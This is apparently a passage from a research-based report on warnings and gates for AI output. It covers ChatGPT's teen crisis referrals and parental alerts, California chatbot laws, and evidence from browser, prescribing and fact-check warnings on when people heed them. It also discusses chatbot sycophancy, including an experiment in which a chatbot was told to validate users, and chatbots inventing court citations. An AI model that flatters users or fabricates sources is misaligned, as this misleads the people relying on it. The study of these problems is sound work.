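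For most families, a three-hour delay after linking probably matters little, because they link the accounts once and use them for months. But a parent who links them because they are already worried may assume the controls work immediately. Unless OpenAI clearly mentions the delay, the parent could take the lack of an alert that evening as a good sign.

ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the reviewers thought it should have made. The activation delay can't explain this, because those referrals go to the teenager in the conversation, not to a linked parent. However, clinical reviewers found much of ChatGPT's crisis advice sound.

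Common Sense has interests on both sides. Its institute gets some of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and it says OpenAI checked a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings. Common Sense also sponsored the California law that it used as a standard for parts of the test.

### What California requires

California has two laws about what a chatbot company must do when it detects this kind of risk. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The law doesn't require the operator to tell a parent or the police.

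Under SB 243, operators must also report the number of these referrals to the state every year, starting in July 2027. The number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral, because a company could report many referrals and still miss a quarter of the people at risk. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals in the Raine case has the same problem.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Its requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance (checking whether a user is a minor), according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI endorsed the law. Common Sense says ChatGPT failed its tests on all three requirements, but the law isn't in force yet, so these failures don't violate it.

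The alerts depend on age assurance. Common Sense's researchers registered some accounts as 19-year-olds and then mentioned middle school, their parents and puberty. Indiana Public Media reports that none of these accounts switched to the teen version, even when the user claimed to be 13. A teenager who lies about their age when registering can therefore avoid the teen safeguards, and improving the self-harm classifier would not fix that.

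### What it costs to act on a flag

The case for acting on more flags is clearest when someone has died and the warning signs are in a log. The burden of doing so is spread across many people whose conversations were harmless, most of whom will never appear in a lawsuit.

Even a very good checker would produce many false flags at the scale of ChatGPT, which OpenAI says had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If a checker for violent threats wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each week, that would be 90,000 people. Reviewing their conversations at ten minutes each would take 15,000 hours a week, the work of about 375 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly referred 1% of those people to the police, officers would visit 900 innocent people every week.

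For each of the 90,000, a stranger would also read a private conversation. Some users might accept this if they knew about it, but many probably don't know. Anthropic says that it may share user information in limited emergencies, if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. That limits what goes to the police, but a reviewer still has to read the conversation first to find out whether it is an emergency.

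A false report to the police can do serious harm, because officers may arrive expecting violence when the person was only writing fiction or was briefly angry. A mistaken alert to a parent is usually less dangerous, but a teenager may be writing to a chatbot because of abuse at home, and the alert could reveal this to the abusive parent. The trusted-contact feature for adults avoids much of this problem because users choose the recipient, but it protects only people who set it up in advance.

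People may stop confiding in the chatbot if they think it will report them. They would then no longer get the crisis message, and the provider would have no flag to act on. This harm is the hardest to estimate, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. As a rough guide, if a parental alert together with a crisis message helped twice as many teenagers as the message alone, alerts would do more good than harm as long as fewer than half of the teenagers at risk stopped confiding. This assumes that those who stop get no help from the chatbot, and it ignores the harm from false alerts, which would lower that threshold below half.

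These harms justify different thresholds for different responses. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a provider can do it on a weak flag. Having a reviewer read a conversation is more intrusive and needs better evidence, though 23 messages flagged with over 90% confidence would surely be enough. Alerting a parent should require stronger evidence still, and a report to the police should require a specific and credible threat that a person has read in context. A provider that uses one high threshold for every response will avoid most false police reports, but no one will review conversations like those the Raines describe.

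## What browsers, hospitals and fact-checkers learned about warnings

Web browsers, hospital prescribing systems and social media platforms were warning people long before anyone attached a verdict to an AI answer. Researchers have measured how often people heed these warnings, and the rates range from about one person in ten to more than nine in ten. Similar measurements are hard to find for AI products.

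### Browser warnings

In 2007, Internet Explorer had two warnings for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. If Microsoft had confirmed that a site was fake, a full-screen warning replaced the page and the user had to choose between leaving and continuing. If the browser only suspected the site, a small box popped up with no choices or advice. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared these two warnings with Firefox's, which also interrupted the user.

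The participants thought they were in a study of online shopping. They bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own accounts. The researchers then sent them emails about invented problems with the orders, with links to fake login pages.

| Warning | Participants | Followed a link | Entered personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 9 |
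| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and any keystroke dismissed it, so people already typing their username could remove it without noticing. Two participants missed it on both fake sites.

With only ten people in each of the two smaller groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also grouped participants by the browser they already used, not at random, so Firefox users may have been more careful to begin with. But the groups were similar in age and internet use, and caution alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 0 out of 20 and 9 out of 20.

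The interrupting warnings protected even people who didn't understand the attack. About a third of the participants who obeyed a warning still believed the emails came from Amazon or eBay and expected to lose their orders.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people respond to browser warnings outside the laboratory. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013, from users who had agreed to share it. By then, both browsers used full-page warnings for phishing, malware (harmful software) and certificate errors, which occur when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

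| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers used the same list of malware and phishing sites. It contained very few mistakes, so almost every warning was correct. Users therefore heeded between 77% and 93% of the warnings, far more than older laboratory studies had led people to expect.

The certificate figures can't be converted into rates at which people heed warnings. Browsers show the same kind of warning when a website's owner has forgotten to renew a certificate as they do during an attack, and they usually can't tell the two apart. Someone who ignores the warning and clicks through to a familiar site with an expired certificate may well be right to do so.

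Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this was the cause, because Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and more people bypassed it. The browsers also differed in which warnings were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, so it didn't repeat the warning as Chrome did. If someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times, the click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let anyone bypass certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people would probably have been most cautious. That alone could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. The design of the warnings, such as Firefox's picture of a policeman, probably contributed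 too, but less than the raw gap suggests.

Chrome's malware figure also ranged from 11% to 25% depending on the week, while Firefox's barely changed. This is probably because Chrome covered the whole page with a warning when a well-known site loaded a single item, such as an advertisement, from a dangerous address. Users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox silently removed the item and showed the rest of the page. A checker that can locate the harmful part of an output could do the same.

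### Prescription alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when they order drugs that interact badly, and doctors override most of these alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reports override rates from 49% to 96% in earlier studies.

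A doctor who overrides an alert may already know about the interaction and have a plan for it, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Alerts can also improve prescribing even if doctors override most of them. In the 2025 review, 8 of 12 randomised trials of interrupting alerts found an improvement. So did 88% of studies that compared prescribing before and after the alerts were introduced, but some of those changes might have happened anyway. None of the randomised trials tested passive alerts.

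#### The trial that an ethics board stopped

The clearest direct test of enforcement was a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues began in August 2006 and published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

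The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians into two groups. In one, the computer responded to an order that would combine the drugs with a "nearly hard stop": it refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could get around this by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which happened only seven times.

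The comparison group followed the hospital's standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk of bleeding and no alert appeared on screen. So the trial compared an enforced gate with a colleague's warning, not with an alert that people could dismiss.

The researchers counted a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57% for the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% for the 148 cases in the comparison group that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar say that the hard stop made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12 and makes the difference sound larger than it was. Clinicians reordered in 43% of cases in the hard-stop group, about half the comparison group's 86.5%.

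The ten-minute limit may distort the result in both directions. If a pharmacist phoned after half an hour and changed the clinician's mind, the trial probably didn't count it, which would make the phone calls look less effective than they were. On the other hand, HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders after a hard stop were for warfarin. Some of those may have come from clinicians who had first stopped the antibiotic, as the alert instructed those who wanted warfarin to do.

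The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, because the board was so sure the alert would work. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers checked for unintended harm every month. They found four cases, all in the hard-stop group. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board stopped the trial after about six months of a planned seven.

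Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says none of the four patients came to harm. The board still had good reason to act. Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert had their treatment disrupted, and three days without a blood thinner can be dangerous.

Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. Compared with the phone calls, it prevented roughly 85 reorders. If one in 20 of those would have led to a serious bleed, the alert prevented about four bleeds, against four disrupted treatments. But many of the alerts concerned the same patients, so it protected fewer than 85 people, and nobody checked how many of the patients who received both drugs bled.

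#### Alerts that only demand a response

A less drastic option is to let the doctor continue only after responding to the alert. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this kind of alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers, comparing it with a commercial alert that required no response.

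Requiring a response made no detectable difference. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. In the browser experiment, by contrast, interrupting people helped a lot. A plausible explanation is that most of the shoppers rarely saw a phishing warning, while a hospital doctor clears alerts all day and can answer one without thinking about it.

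A later review by researchers at Yale covered 32 articles on hard stops, which they define as alerts that prevent an action altogether or require a third party to override them. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops with alerts that doctors could override themselves, and that hard stops did better in three. None compared how often the two kinds harmed patients. The evidence that blocking changes behaviour is reasonably good, but the Philadelphia trial is unusual in having looked for harm.

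The review also found that people work around hard stops. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, they avoided the template and the records didn't improve. In another study, staff seemed to enter false values to stay below the alert's threshold. The second workaround is more worrying because the false values stay in the patient's record.

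### Why repeated warnings stop working

A nurse interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* described a pop-up about allergies that appeared during conversations with patients. "These pop-ups occur so often, I hardly notice them anymore," she said. This decline in attention to a repeated warning is called habituation.

Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between the two interrupting warnings in the phishing experiment. Half of the Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users. Many of the Internet Explorer users had probably seen a similar page that the browser used for certificate errors, which are often harmless. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One participant said every previous warning had been a false positive. So people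 can come to ignore a warning that is nearly always right because it looks like one that is usually wrong.

The field data show a similar pattern. The most common certificate error in Chrome caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. They clicked through only 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common, and took longer to do it. People who clicked through any certificate warning generally decided faster than people who left.

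In the Philadelphia trial, the hard stop worked best in the first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert was wearing off. Clinicians willing to avoid the combination may also have learned to do so after one or two alerts and stopped triggering them. The later alerts would then have gone mostly to clinicians who had a reason to insist or who would never have followed the alert.

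Experiments that control how often people see a warning avoid this problem. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used a brain scanner to measure people's responses to repeated security warnings. The brain's response fell with repetition, but less so when the warning kept changing its appearance. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested warnings about phone app permissions in a three-week field experiment. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was again smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

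Changing a warning's appearance is easy, and these results suggest it's worth doing. But it only slows the decline in attention, and it doesn't reduce false alarms. If most warnings are wrong, getting people to pay attention to them for longer mainly wastes more of their time.

### Labels on false news

Fact-check labels work differently from browser warnings because the reader usually sees the claim and the label together. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce belief in false posts and willingness to share them. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and the content, but labels generally work across political parties. Much of this research relies on surveys of what people believe or would share, which are weaker evidence than the browser data on what people did.

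Labels can also affect posts that don't have them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people true and false headlines. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings lowered belief in the labelled headlines, but participants who saw warnings rated the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate than participants who saw no labels did.

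If somebody has checked every item, readers can reasonably infer that an unlabelled one passed. But fact-checkers can check only a small share of what people post on social media, so a missing label there usually means that nobody has looked. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect went away, presumably because readers could then see that an unlabelled headline hadn't been checked.

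This can cancel out the benefit of labelling. Suppose a platform labels one in ten false posts, and labels reduce belief in those posts by nine percentage points. If belief in each of the other nine rises by one point, average belief in false posts stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI product that marks answers as possibly wrong. Say that 10% of its answers are wrong and that the checker flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. If it checks every answer, about 5.5% of the unflagged ones are still wrong. That is better than 10%, but if a user treats a missing flag as approval, about one in every 18 answers they trust will be wrong. If the checker has time for only a tenth of the answers, 9.6% of the unflagged ones are wrong, so a missing flag is almost no evidence that an answer is right. The product should therefore show which answers it has checked. This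 is especially important when a check times out, because the answer will otherwise look like one that passed.

### When a warning works

The evidence supports five conditions, some better than others. The case for interrupting people with a warning rests on the phishing experiment, and the trial with painkillers shows that an interruption isn't enough if people can dismiss it by reflex.

A warning should also be specific and give the details where people will see them. Chrome named the certificate error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by 24 points between the most and least ignored of the three common errors. Firefox gave the details only in a second window, after the user had already decided to go on, and the type of error made little difference. This comparison shows that people use specific information when they have it, but not that they heed specific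 warnings more overall, because users clicked through Chrome's certificate warning more often than Firefox's. Putting the details behind a link is even less useful, since Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Warnings should be rare, and they should usually be right. These conditions are hard to separate, because nearly every system that warns constantly is wrong most of the time. Firefox's malware and certificate warnings differ in accuracy, and users clicked through the less accurate kind more than four times as often. The Yale review mentions a hard stop that doctors accepted well, probably because they seldom saw it. This evidence is all observational, but in the phishing experiment, nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it, which suggests that accuracy matters a great deal.

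The last condition is an easy and safe alternative. Two Internet Explorer users closed the phishing warning without reading it, went back to the email, and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times and then gave up, thinking the website was broken. They were safe because closing the warning kept them off the site. The Philadelphia alert lacked a safe alternative, because a doctor who gave up and moved on could leave a patient without a necessary drug.

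### What should carry over to AI output

The findings on attention should apply to AI products too, because they don't depend on what the warning is about. A line of small print under every chatbot answer is passive, unspecific and constantly shown, so there is little reason to expect it to have much effect. Studies of AI disclaimers test this directly. People are likely to habituate to prompts that ask them to approve each of an agent's actions, as they do to drug alerts.

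The high heeding rates for malware warnings are much less likely to carry over. People heeded those warnings when nearly all of them were right, but only about one in 12 flags from the hypothetical checker in the earlier calculation is correct, and users would soon notice. If Firefox's rate of 93% did carry over, warnings would be an excellent option. The checker would prevent about 835 harms in 1,000, compared with 900 for a gate, and users could still get the harmless outputs that it flagged by mistake.

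Obeying a warning is also harder with AI. Someone who leaves a phishing site loses nothing of value, but someone who obeys a warning not to trust an answer about a medicine still needs to know the dose. Including a pharmacist's number or a link to the official leaflet would bring the warning closer to the conditions in which browser warnings work. Timing is another difference, because a browser warns before the page loads, while a flag on a streamed answer comes too late, once the person has started reading.

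Browser warnings protect the person who sees them, which is perhaps their largest difference from warnings on AI outputs. If a user asks a chatbot to help with a scam, the victims will be other people, so warning the user that the answer may be harmful gives them no reason to stop. The heeding rate for such harms is probably close to zero however good the warning is, so a provider that wants to prevent them has to withhold the output.

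A provider that does so should expect harm like that in the Philadelphia trial, and may find it harder to detect. The researchers found the four disrupted treatments because the ethics board made them check every month, and because a hospital keeps records of which drugs its patients should have had. A chatbot provider can count the answers it blocks, but it usually doesn't learn what happened to the people who needed those answers.

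## Do people act on warnings about AI output?

Experiments on AI warnings have found everything from no detectable effect to a doubling of correct decisions. One reason is that researchers use the word "warning" for three different messages:

- A standing disclaimer appears with every answer, whatever the answer contains. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is an example.
- A tendency warning describes how a system often goes wrong, for instance that it tends to agree with its users.
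- An item-level flag is a verdict on one answer or part of an answer, such as red shading on a number that is probably wrong.

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can make people check more, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, because it is the same on right and wrong ones. Flagging individual answers can help them decide, if the checker that raises the flags is accurate enough.

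People do seem to need the help. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss tricky questions with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers chose. Without any feedback, a chatbot that was wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, those figures became 21% and 67%. So people did act on evidence that a chatbot was unreliable, but they couldn't get that evidence from the conversation itself. (The feedback was always correct, unlike a real checker, and it came too late to help with the answer it concerned.)

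### Standing disclaimers

A good test of a warning should measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both. Each of their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants answered first on their own and again after reading advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for correct answers. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

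One group got plain advice. Another got the same advice followed by a fixed sentence telling them to verify it. A third group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted. The last got "implicit answers", in which the model argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. The table shows the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer.

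| Advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer improved both figures. Bo and colleagues combine them by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean that people can't tell right advice from wrong. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

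That would be an excellent result for a single sentence, but it is probably fragile. The researchers made twelve comparisons of this ratio, counting three definitions of following advice about the jars. Only this one was significant, and one in twelve could easily be chance. With the jars, the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright, but it may also have made them less willing to adopt a good one (39% with the disclaimer against 47% without, not a significant difference).

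Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues point out that regular users may learn to ignore it, as doctors do with drug alerts.

Other tests of disclaimers have had mixed results. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, Kıyak and colleagues asked medical students to make diagnoses with ChatGPT's help. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they took its advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

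It is often hard to tell why a disclaimer failed. To heed one, a person has to become sceptical, check the answer, find the error, and then change their decision. According to Blanchard and colleagues, nearly every study measures reliance on the answer, but few measure the earlier steps.

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer might backfire by making the system look honest. One respondent did say that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The idea is worth testing, but this study is too weak to support it. The 52 respondents, most of them young and highly educated, gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, health and AI, but didn't have to make any decisions. The position and prominence of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them.

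Respondents' ratings of the disclaimer's influence are doubtful, because they rated it at 3.12 out of 5 even when a paragraph had no disclaimer, not much below the 3.23 to 3.40 for paragraphs that had one. According to the paper's subtitle, disclaimers create overconfidence, but Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted the paragraphs more with a disclaimer than without.

### Warnings about a system's tendencies

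Lawmakers have proposed warning labels to protect people, especially minors, from the social and psychological harms of chatbots. One source of these harms is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels help.

Each of the 2,610 people in their analysis discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout:

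- Basic: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- Sycophancy: the chatbot is AI, and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- Impact: the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. It identifies the chatbot as AI but doesn't mention mistakes, so the experiment didn't test the usual kind of disclaimer. The other two banners, which contain tendency warnings, lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. People also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt just as understood and cared for.

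Participants then rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. None of the banners made a statistically significant difference to these ratings.

A result like this can mean that a warning doesn't work, or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. To distinguish between the two, the researchers preregistered the smallest effect that would matter to them, 0.15 standard deviations. If a warning increased people's willingness to repair a conflict by this small amount, a random person who saw it would be more willing than a random person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The researchers would conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

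The table shows their estimates in standard deviations, with the signs arranged so that positive numbers mean the warning helped.

| Banner | Less convinced of being right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

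Only two of the six intervals clearly end below 0.15, those for willingness to repair under the basic and impact banners. The result for the basic banner and being right is borderline, and the other three are inconclusive. The title's claim that labels don't shift the AI's influence is therefore too strong, but the abstract's claim that they don't "reliably" reduce it is fair.

The impact banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the contrast between trust and influence is also weaker than it appears.

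Still, the experiment makes large benefits unlikely, and it tested the warnings under favourable conditions. They stayed on the screen throughout, and they were accurate because the researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. But the experiment didn't include a chatbot that didn't flatter people for comparison, so we can't tell how much influence a perfect warning would have removed.

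Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the banners did not change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them.

Tendency warnings may work better if they are more specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. This made people better at catching errors and relying on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. Someone who knows that a system is bad at reading blurry photographs, for example, knows which answers to check, whereas the sycophancy banner applied equally to everything the chatbot wrote.

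### Flags on particular answers

Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that coloured a word pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and red if below about 37%. People who saw the highlighting followed less of the wrong advice and also less of the right advice, although the second difference could be due to chance.

If both differences are real and both mistakes are equally bad, highlighting helps only when more than 44% of the advice that people disagree with is wrong. If only 10% is wrong, people would respond correctly to about 64% of that advice without highlighting and 53% with it. These figures assume that people react the same way when errors are rarer, which they may not. Still, this kind of flag could do more harm than good in a product whose answers are mostly correct.

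Part of the problem is probably that the highlights didn't show whether the advice was right. A model can give a word a low probability simply because several other words would fit equally well. Highlighting also didn't help people judge their own decisions better, since their confidence rose more after wrong choices about the logic advice than after right ones.

A similar signal worked much better in an earlier experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people choose between pairs of cars using an AI search tool built on GPT-3. The better car had more cargo space for its length. The researchers set up the tool to be mostly right on the first two pairs but often wrong on the first query about the third. One group saw low-confidence measurements in red, another saw low-confidence ones in red and high-confidence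 ones in green, and a third saw plain text.

On the third pair, only 26% of the people with plain text chose the right car, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With red flags, 53% chose correctly, and with both colours, 58% did. Accuracy on the first two pairs was high and about the same in all three groups, so there was no sign that the flags made people reject good answers.

According to the search records, the flags helped by prompting people to check doubtful answers. Among people who asked the tool for the entire comparison in their first query, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question about the third pair, where the answer was doubtful, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the second pair, where the answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 people with colours asked one, so a few checks were unnecessary.

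These people had an easy way to act on a flag. It pointed to one number, which they could ask about again, and the researchers had made sure that the tool would then have the correct figures. The participants who got highlighted logic advice couldn't ask follow-up questions and had been told not to consult outside sources, so they could only reread the argument. Browser warnings also work better when people have an easy, safe alternative.

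These two experiments give a rough idea of how many mistakes a warning prevents:

| Warning | Mistakes without it | Mistakes with it | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, Bo and colleagues | 56% | 44% | 21% |
| Highlighted words, Bo and colleagues | 56% | 38% | 32% |
| Red flags, Spatharioti and colleagues | 74% | 47% | 36% |
| Red and green flags, Spatharioti and colleagues | 74% | 42% | 43% |

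A mistake here means following wrong logic advice or choosing the wrong third car. The samples are small and the participants were new to the warnings, so the figures may be too high for everyday use. If a flag prevented a third of the harms it correctly identified, the earlier hypothetical checker, which detects 90% of harms, would prevent about 300 harms in 1,000 with a flag and 900 with a gate. The estimate of 300 applies only to users who want to avoid the harm.

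#### Labels that people misread

The largest recent experiment on item-level flags is less encouraging, although it measured opinions rather than decisions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the drug five times too high.

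Many of the screenshots also showed how confident the chatbot was. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62, so they still thought the low-confidence answers were fairly accurate. The effect may have been so small because people had no decision to make and no way to check anything.

Another possible reason is that people don't agree on what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. A developer who shows "85% confident" as a caution may lead some users to skip checking the answer. A specific warning, such as "We couldn't find a source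 for this dose", would be harder to misread.

#### When the flag is wrong or missing

A wrong verdict can leave people worse off than no verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had various kinds of AI assistance with raters who had none. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its judgement did not do significantly worse than unassisted raters. Those who saw its judgement and confidence did worse, and those who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning did worse still. The reported effects imply that a rater who would be right 60% of the time alone would be right about 51% of the time with the judgement and confidence, and about 41% with the judgement, evidence and reasoning. A fuller explanation can therefore make a wrong verdict more harmful, even though people need details to act on a right one.

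Highlighting the support for an answer has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in a question that it had used in its answer, and people judged whether the answer was right. With the highlights, they recognised 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without them, and took nearly 25% less time. But they caught only 55% of wrong answers, which was worse than without the highlights and not much better than guessing.

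*SpanUQ* (2026) raises the concern, without testing it, that when some text is highlighted as doubtful, readers will assume the rest has been checked, much as they do with unlabelled headlines. This is most dangerous when a model is confidently wrong. Some checkers ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty, so they find almost no uncertainty if the model repeats the same false claim every time.

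Cues that help people check an AI answer have worked better than explanations of it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, meaning statements that can't all be true, while explanations could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

In Blanchard and colleagues' review, the closest thing to a failed citation check is a message that no data exist to support an answer. Kaate and colleagues tested such messages with AI-generated customer profiles that made up replies to unanswerable questions, and the review lists them among the cues that have changed people's behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a company's chatbot would show such a message on its own, but a separate checker that looked up each source could.

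### Invented citations in court filings

Most evidence from outside the laboratory concerns lawyers. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for submitting AI-generated filings with invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treat these cases as a professional failure to check the filings, rather than excusing them as a tool's errors.

Lawyers have a duty to check their citations, know how to do it, and can lose a great deal if they don't. Looking up a case usually takes only a few minutes. Some lawyers have still filed cases that a chatbot invented, so a standing disclaimer can't guarantee that people will check AI output. But the filings don't show how often disclaimers fail, and some of these lawyers may never have seen one.

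We don't have a current count of court filings that cite invented cases, but even an exact count couldn't show how often lawyers heed the disclaimer. A lawyer who reads it, looks up the case and deletes the citation leaves nothing for a court to find. Suppose courts had caught 1,000 invented citations and missed none. If chatbots had given lawyers 100,000 in total, lawyers would have removed 99% of them, but if the total were 2,000, they would have removed only half. Some of those removals would have happened even without a warning.

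The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It can rise because more lawyers use AI, or because judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for such errors, even if lawyers check their work as carefully as before.

A company that makes legal software could measure the heeding rate directly. Its program would look up every citation in a draft and flag any it couldn't find, and the company would count how many of the invented ones the lawyer removed before filing. It should also count the genuine citations that lawyers removed after a false flag, because the database may lack a real but obscure case, and deleting the citation could weaken a client's argument.

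## Holding an action for human approval

A held action doesn't happen unless someone approves it, whereas a person who ignores a warning has already received the output. If the reviewer is away, the action is delayed, which can cause harm if it was urgent. A hold also provides no protection if the reviewer approves everything.

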